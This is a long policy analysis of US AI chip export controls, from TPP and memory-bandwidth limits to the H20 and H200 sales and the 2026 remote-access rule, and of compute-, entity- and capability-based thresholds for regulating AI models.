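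The second limit reflected how companies train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting. The old MTOPS rating for computers did not account for link speed.

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 for a Chinese version, the A800. In 2023 it made the H800 by slowing the links of the much faster H100 from 900 to 400. It also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training does not.

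The slower links did little harm. They connect the eight chips inside a server. Data passing between servers uses a separate network, which typically ran at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip even for the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks. According to its technical report, the engineers set aside part of each chip to move data, made the chips calculate while data was in transit, and limited how many servers handled each piece of text. V3 matched leading American models on many tests.

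CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what a company could do with many weaker chips. It adds that manufacturers could understate the link speed, or sell chips whose link speed the buyer could change later.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits. It dropped link speed as a criterion, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* notes, which put the A800 and H800 under control. BIS kept the other measure and named it total processing performance (TPP):

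TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP whether it is calculated from the 8-bit or the 16-bit speed. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It used the two measures together for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
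|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may demand a licence |

The density threshold made it harder to avoid the rule by combining smaller chips. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If a manufacturer cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.04. Four equal chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not need licences, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

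The revision also covered a graphics card for home gaming, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia replaced it in China with the slightly slower RTX 4090 D, which has about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Nvidia made it from the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units disabled. Its density is therefore 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold in the last row of the table, so that row didn't cover the H20 either.

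| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. Memory matters most when a trained model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's weights for each new word or part of a word. For example, a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 can write about 19% faster for a single user. The H100 is far better for training, and it is also faster when a server answers many users at once, because the server then reads the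 weights once for all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

TPP captured none of this because it counts only arithmetic. It suited the main worry in 2022, which was training. By 2025 companies were selling models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the H20 was well suited to running them. In December 2024 BIS had begun to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in such chips, but only as a separate product, so Chinese companies could still buy it as part of an H20.

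In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The US government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, and sales effectively stopped.

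### The H200 and two sets of licences

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's processor and better memory. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with a rule that set limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to figures in the National Law Review (2026), AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4% under the limit. Both chips were already on sale, so this time BIS fitted the limit to the products.

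Adding memory bandwidth to the limit corrected the flaw that the H20 had exposed, but the limit was set high enough to allow the H200, a much better chip. Press reports usually call the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, which is roughly right for arithmetic. Its memory is only 20% faster, however, so its advantage is mainly in training.

Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity a manufacturer shipped to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips faced a 25% tariff on entering the United States for testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think that selling an older chip while withholding the newest could slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

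Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, but in January 2026 Chinese customs officers told agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that the US government had approved about ten buyers for up to 75,000 chips each and that none had received any. Later reports put the allowance at 100,000.

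China then set up its own licensing. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes how the state planning agency approves each purchase and makes companies keep most of their chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them in November without explanation. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

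### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in another country. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the early example of iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the American blacklist that used A100s through cloud providers. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of American AI chips.

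In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited use, such as work for military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). It did not require a licence for ordinary commercial renting. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, but the Senate did not pass it.

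BIS acted without the bill. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it will give companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. This is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The National Law Review gives an H100 a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

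12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without passing the limit, but only 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 222 B300s. As chips improve, a fixed limit covers ever smaller installations, just as the supercomputer limit of 1991 came to cover desktop computers. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme published by the Biden administration in January 2025 but never enforced, would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The November rule repealed it, including its control on model weights.

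A company that stayed under the limit could still train a large model. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, and at the same efficiency, 757 H100s would take about five months. But leading American companies now train on more than 100,000 chips, so the company could not match them by this route alone.

### Linked data centres and customers' customers

Earlier computer controls had failed because buyers could combine machines that were each below the limit. The November rule deals with this by adding up the chips in linked data centres, which BIS defines as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked, so a company that rents 700 H100s at each of three linked sites has 2,100 under the rule.

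If the sites are not linked, the company can apparently rent 700 chips at each without triggering the new requirement. This makes the rule easier to evade for running a finished model than for training a large one. Unlinked sites work well for running a model, since each can hold its own copy and serve its own users, but they are much less useful for training, which needs the chips to exchange results.

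The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. A Singaporean intermediary with no Chinese owners could therefore bring the data centre it uses over the limit.

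A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS treats a later change of use as a new transfer, even if the current owner had no part in the original import. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to those that apply but get no answer by then.

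BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, if the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates any new content does not qualify. The same chips can do both jobs, so the exemption depends on what the customer tells the data centre. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

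Two weaknesses in the rule could matter more than the number. As written, it does not cover renting from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, given BIS's earlier advice and its support for a bill that would have granted that authority. BIS says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, though many operators had understood otherwise.

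### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling bypasses the performance limits because the buyer gets the unmodified chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could do as much arithmetic as about 936,000 H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast legal sales of just over a million H20s in China that year, so smuggling may have supplied nearly as much computing power for training as legal sales did.

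The range is wide because investigators see only the cases that go wrong. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, American officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They began investigating in 2024, and Singapore and Malaysia are investigating too.

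Renting was probably the safer choice for most companies while it was lawful, or seemed to be. The November rule makes renting harder, which raises the reward for smuggling. The licences for the five extra countries are meant to guard against smuggling.

### The effect on China's computing power

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China 15%. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies had reasons to hide theirs. The gap also reflects how much more American companies spend.

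Shortages inside China are better evidence that the controls have an effect. According to a leaked transcript from May 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a new model and had been allotted 16,000. He put Huawei's output for the year at about 750,000. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run models, but most still train on Nvidia's.

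Beijing also contributed to this shortage. The ten or so approved companies together had permission to buy at least 750,000 H200s, as many chips as Huawei expected to make, but Beijing kept most of those chips out of the mainland. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to slow their own AI companies to protect domestic chipmakers. This undermines the argument that selling older chips will keep China dependent on American ones, at least while Beijing can decide how many to let in.

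CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains the reasoning behind the original controls. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology, so a control that covered only military buyers or military end uses would fail. This is a strong argument for covering the whole country, but it means that chips for a shop's chatbot face the same limit as chips for a weapons laboratory.

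Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and its co-founder Jensen Huang has said its share fell to zero. Huawei surprised Washington in September 2023 with a phone containing a processor that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made using a more advanced process than the controls were supposed to allow. Still, China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before 2022, and in 2026 Huawei could not meet demand. The controls have probably sped up that effort but not yet made it succeed.

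The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China build better models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. This is clearly true of chips for training, of which China has no adequate domestic supply. But a model's quality depends on more than computing power. In July 2026, after nearly four years of controls on the chips used to train advanced models, the Chinese company Moonshot released K3, which Goel describes as almost rivalling the most advanced American models.

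## Training compute as the threshold for AI models, 2023 to 2026

The chip controls limit how fast a machine can calculate. From October 2023 governments also set thresholds for the total number of operations used to train an AI model. A developer can reach the same total with fast chips in a month or slow ones in a year. Developers therefore can't stay under the threshold by linking many small machines, a method that defeated the supercomputer limits of the 1990s. The threshold's weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

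### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators want to identify a dangerous model before its release, and preferably before its training. They can test a model's abilities only once it is finished and count its users only once it is released, but they can learn its training compute earlier because developers budget for it at the start. Heim and Koessler make this their main argument for the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They add that training compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so small developers stay below the threshold.

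An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ would cost $14 million, so a developer would not cross either threshold by accident.

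Compute has also tracked capability. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With the constants that Google's DeepMind published in 2022, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens has an error of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the error to 1.81.

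Developers were willing to spend so much on this improvement because it is predictable. It is also smooth, and nothing in the formula changes suddenly up to the roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations used for the larger of these two models. Scaling laws are a reason to expect more from a model with more compute, but they don't show how much compute a model needs before it can help with a weapon.

### The American order and the European Act

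President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal links. Such a cluster, running at full speed, could pass 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

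Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. These models are small compared with chatbots but might help design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold and 1% of the general one.

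President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had set its own threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including its abilities, its number of users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the Union have access to it.

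European Commission guidelines of July 2025 use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only a guide, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much compute was used to train it. Developers of models above this figure have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, summarise its training data and respect copyright.

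The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

American states adopted the figure from the revoked order. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later training towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028,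 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export control 4E091 | 10²⁶, unpublished weights only | Get a licence to send weights abroad | Never enforced, removed November 2026 |
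| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guide | Document the model and its data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Report on models and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

None of these governments has an independent technical way to check the totals that developers report, as Ansari points out in an earlier paper. Cloud companies keep records of chip-hours for billing, but a developer can split its work among several providers or use its own data centre. Ansari cites estimates that chips with built-in counters would take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

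### An export control on model weights

Only one of these rules was an export control. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would presume approval for 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and denial for everyone else. Companies based in the partner countries could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security standards.

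BIS said it chose such a strict policy because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could have the model's full abilities permanently, and because one stolen copy could spread anywhere on ordinary computers. Weights are easier to smuggle than crates of chips because they fit on a few disks.

Under the rule, foreigners could still use a controlled model over the internet, much as countries without rockets can buy satellite launches. The entry also required an American licence for weights trained in a foreign data centre built around controlled American chips.

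BIS chose 10²⁶ by the same reasoning that Goodman's team had used to calculate a floor for supercomputers in 1995. It said that a control below that line would be ineffective because the weights of such models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It expected the next generation, above the line, to make it significantly easier to produce weapons and other threats. When BIS published the rule, it didn't believe that any existing model met the entry's terms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

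Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. BIS argued that small companies and safety researchers depended on them, and that the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in Brazil, but not to publish them. The early control on hacking software had also made it easier to publish to everyone than to send to one recipient.

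BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, because no one would have a reason to steal it. This built foreign availability into the entry. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that figure would leave the list without any petition or finding. But according to Mondaq, BIS measured power by the number of training operations. A published model that reached the same ability with a tenth of the compute would not have removed any closed models from the list, even though it would have made controlling them just as pointless.

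A further allowance covered companies that adapted published models for their own use. Their closed versions stayed off the list if the added training was no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. This made no difference for a published model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, because adding 10²⁵ would bring the total to only half the threshold. The allowance was meant for when people published models at or above the threshold, and BIS knew of none in January 2025.

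Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule nevertheless remained law. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule. In May 2026, they concluded that it was and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. In July 2026, the National Law Review pointed out that officials could revive the control on weights without notice.

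In November 2026, BIS's rule on rented chips removed the entry for model weights and its extension to weights trained abroad (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS had not enforced the entry during its 22 months on the list, so there is no record of how companies would have classified their models or tried to stay below the threshold. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent the company an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on end-use controls.

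### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text in its training can estimate its compute:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that this count leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which is usually a small share of the total in training.

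DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its training text had 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. Using all 671 billion weights in the calculation would overstate the total at 6 × 10²⁵, well over the European threshold, by counting operations the chips never perform.

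DeepSeek's reported chip time provides a second check on the compute estimate. Dividing the estimate by 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds, gives roughly 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a believable third of the H800's 16-bit peak, so the two sets of published figures agree. DeepSeek could hide a much larger run only by misstating both sets in a consistent way.

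| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |

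GLM-5 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimates cover only the main training run, but European law also counts later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. OpenAI and other leading American companies have stopped publishing the training compute of their best models, so outsiders guess it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

### Better methods lower the compute that a given ability needs

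Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, used more than eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which was released five months later. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests, but the European presumption of systemic risk, which is based on training compute, covered only the Llama model.

This was an unusually large step in a steady trend. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. The table applies both rates to an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations.

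| Years later | Compute needed if it halves each year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, training a model with the ability that worried BIS in January 2025 would take less compute by January 2027 than DeepSeek-V3 did. At the slower rate, it would still take more than the European threshold, but far less than the American one.

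Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual technical progress, not evasion. A developer that only cuts compute to get below the threshold gets a worse model. The largest developers also use the better methods, and the compute in their biggest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore still covers the most advanced models. It also covers a growing number of less advanced ones. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that over 30 models had passed 10²⁵.

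Whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on which danger concerns them. If the danger comes from being the first to reach some new ability, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the largest models, or it will burden companies that are years behind. If the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models need less training compute to acquire it. A single threshold can't address both dangers. Supercomputer regulators faced a similar choice and kept raising their limit.

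### Later training, reused models and longer thinking

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to get a capable model with less training compute than the thresholds assume. They want to repair the thresholds rather than abolish them. In Ansari's summary, a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a bigger one, or let the finished model do more computation when someone uses it.

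Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by fine-tuning V3, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. On a hard American mathematics contest, V3 answered 39% of the questions correctly and R1 answered 80%. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. That figure excludes failed experiments, but even several times as much would be a small addition.

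Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can improve a model as much as multiplying its original compute by 5 to 20. For V3, that would equal 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. They still recommend counting only the main run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and many companies may fine-tune the same model, so measuring it again each time would take a lot of work and hardly change the number. The European and Californian rules do include later training. By Heim and Koessler's figures, neither approach solves the problem, because adding 5% more compute can bring a much larger change in ability.

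A law can deal with reuse more easily, because it can require a developer to count the compute used to train the model it started from. Without such a requirement, a company could take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, train it with another 3 × 10²⁵, and report only the second figure. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new one if it adds more than a third of the original compute. An improvement like R1, at 5%, would fall well below that threshold. Distillation is harder to count, because the developer has only the other model's answers and may not know how much compute was used to train that model.

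The fourth method requires no extra training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times and keep the best result. If it finds a working attack on a program in 5% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Repeated attempts work well when a computer can check each one, as it can with an attack on software. They help much less with a recipe for a pathogen, which somebody would have to test in a laboratory.

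Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If V3 writes 10,000 tokens in each of the 100 attempts, the whole search takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or one 45-millionth of its training compute. A company that serves millions of customers can't afford to do this for every question, but an attacker may have only one question. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ when it can search, though this ratio is only illustrative. None of the training thresholds in the table of rules includes the computation used in such searches.

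### A first filter or a final decision

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that regulators had chosen figures without evidence for them. One example was Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within a year. The objection holds for compute as well as size, because by the formula above Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models, took 7 × 10²³.

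Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risk, so they argue that it should decide only which models get further scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the government and tests the model, and the test results determine what precautions the developer must take. They think Hooker misjudges the thresholds by treating them as final decisions.

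This is a good defence of the American order, which mostly required reports, and of the European Act, under which a developer can contest the presumption. It doesn't fit 4E091, under which a model's compute determined whether its weights needed a licence, and officials would presume denial for most destinations. No test result could take a model off the list. A ban also needs a higher threshold than a filter does, because a harmless model caught by a filter only has to go through some testing, while a ban set that low would stop a lot of harmless trade.

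A compute threshold used as a filter can still miss dangerous models, and nobody has to test a model that falls below it. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that this matters most for weapons. They report that the Ukrainian military runs models with millions of weights, a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on cheap portable computers. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A compute threshold low enough to cover such systems would also cover most of the AI industry.

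They are right about targeting software, but the thresholds were meant for single models that could help with many kinds of harm, and until recently such models did need very large amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler would leave narrow systems to other rules. The biological threshold in Biden's order was an attempt at such a rule, but it too measured compute, which was the wrong thing to measure. When the Arc Institute, an American research centre, built the biological model Evo 2, it left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. That made the model much less useful for designing such viruses but barely changed the compute needed to train it.

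Gupta and Reddie also think a threshold is easy to bargain away if it isn't tied to a defined harm. When Commerce announced the end of the 2025 rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, but did not explain why the risks BIS had described four months earlier no longer justified requiring a licence.

### Regulating the developer by size or spending

If a model's compute is an unreliable guide, a law could apply to the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for instance a billion dollars a year. The duties would cover everything such a company does, including small models, models it uses only internally, and the security of its research secrets.

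A threshold based on a company's spending or revenue avoids several weaknesses of a compute threshold. A company can't escape the law by training a model more efficiently, fine-tuning it with little compute, or using more compute when it runs. Auditors already check spending and revenue, but nobody checks training compute totals. Much of what a safety law requires, such as protecting weights and reporting incidents, also concerns the company's conduct rather than the properties of a single model.

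But money is also a proxy, and a revenue threshold would miss a developer with rich investors and nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company, but regulators would have to define what counts as AI research, and a large bank or carmaker might exceed the threshold without having a dangerous model. Companies could also divide the work among subsidiaries. California's law prevents this by counting the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

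California's fullest duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. This exempts a small company that trains one big model and a rich company that trains only models below the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue could therefore build a model like DeepSeek-V3, at 3% of the compute threshold, without taking on any of these duties.

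A test based on company size is even less useful in export control. A licensing officer has to decide whether a particular file may leave the country, and the sender may be a cloud company, a customer or a thief. The officer can't tell from the developer's accounts what the file can do. Regulators could use company size to decide which companies must secure their weights and test their models, but an export list would still need a threshold based on some property of the model itself.

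## Measured capability as the threshold, 2023 to 2026

The most direct property for a control list to use would be what a model can do. A capability threshold covers a model once tests or expert judgment indicate that it has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Anthropic wrote such thresholds into its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google later did the same. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a capability threshold for hacking. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Its letter named the models but gave no criteria.

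### What developers count as a dangerous ability

The companies' policies list abilities that could lead to severe harm and the safeguards that a model with each ability needs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it could not put its safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it three times since, most recently on 26 May (Anthropic 2026). The company says it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but admits that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Even where state law makes large developers publish such policies, each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the policy.

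Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace rare experts. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

For the next version, Mythos 5.2, the company gave specialists 16 hours to work with the model on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days unaided, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5, a weaker model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model mostly helped teams produce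 plans faster, and those plans were unlikely to work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. The blogger agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed that threshold.

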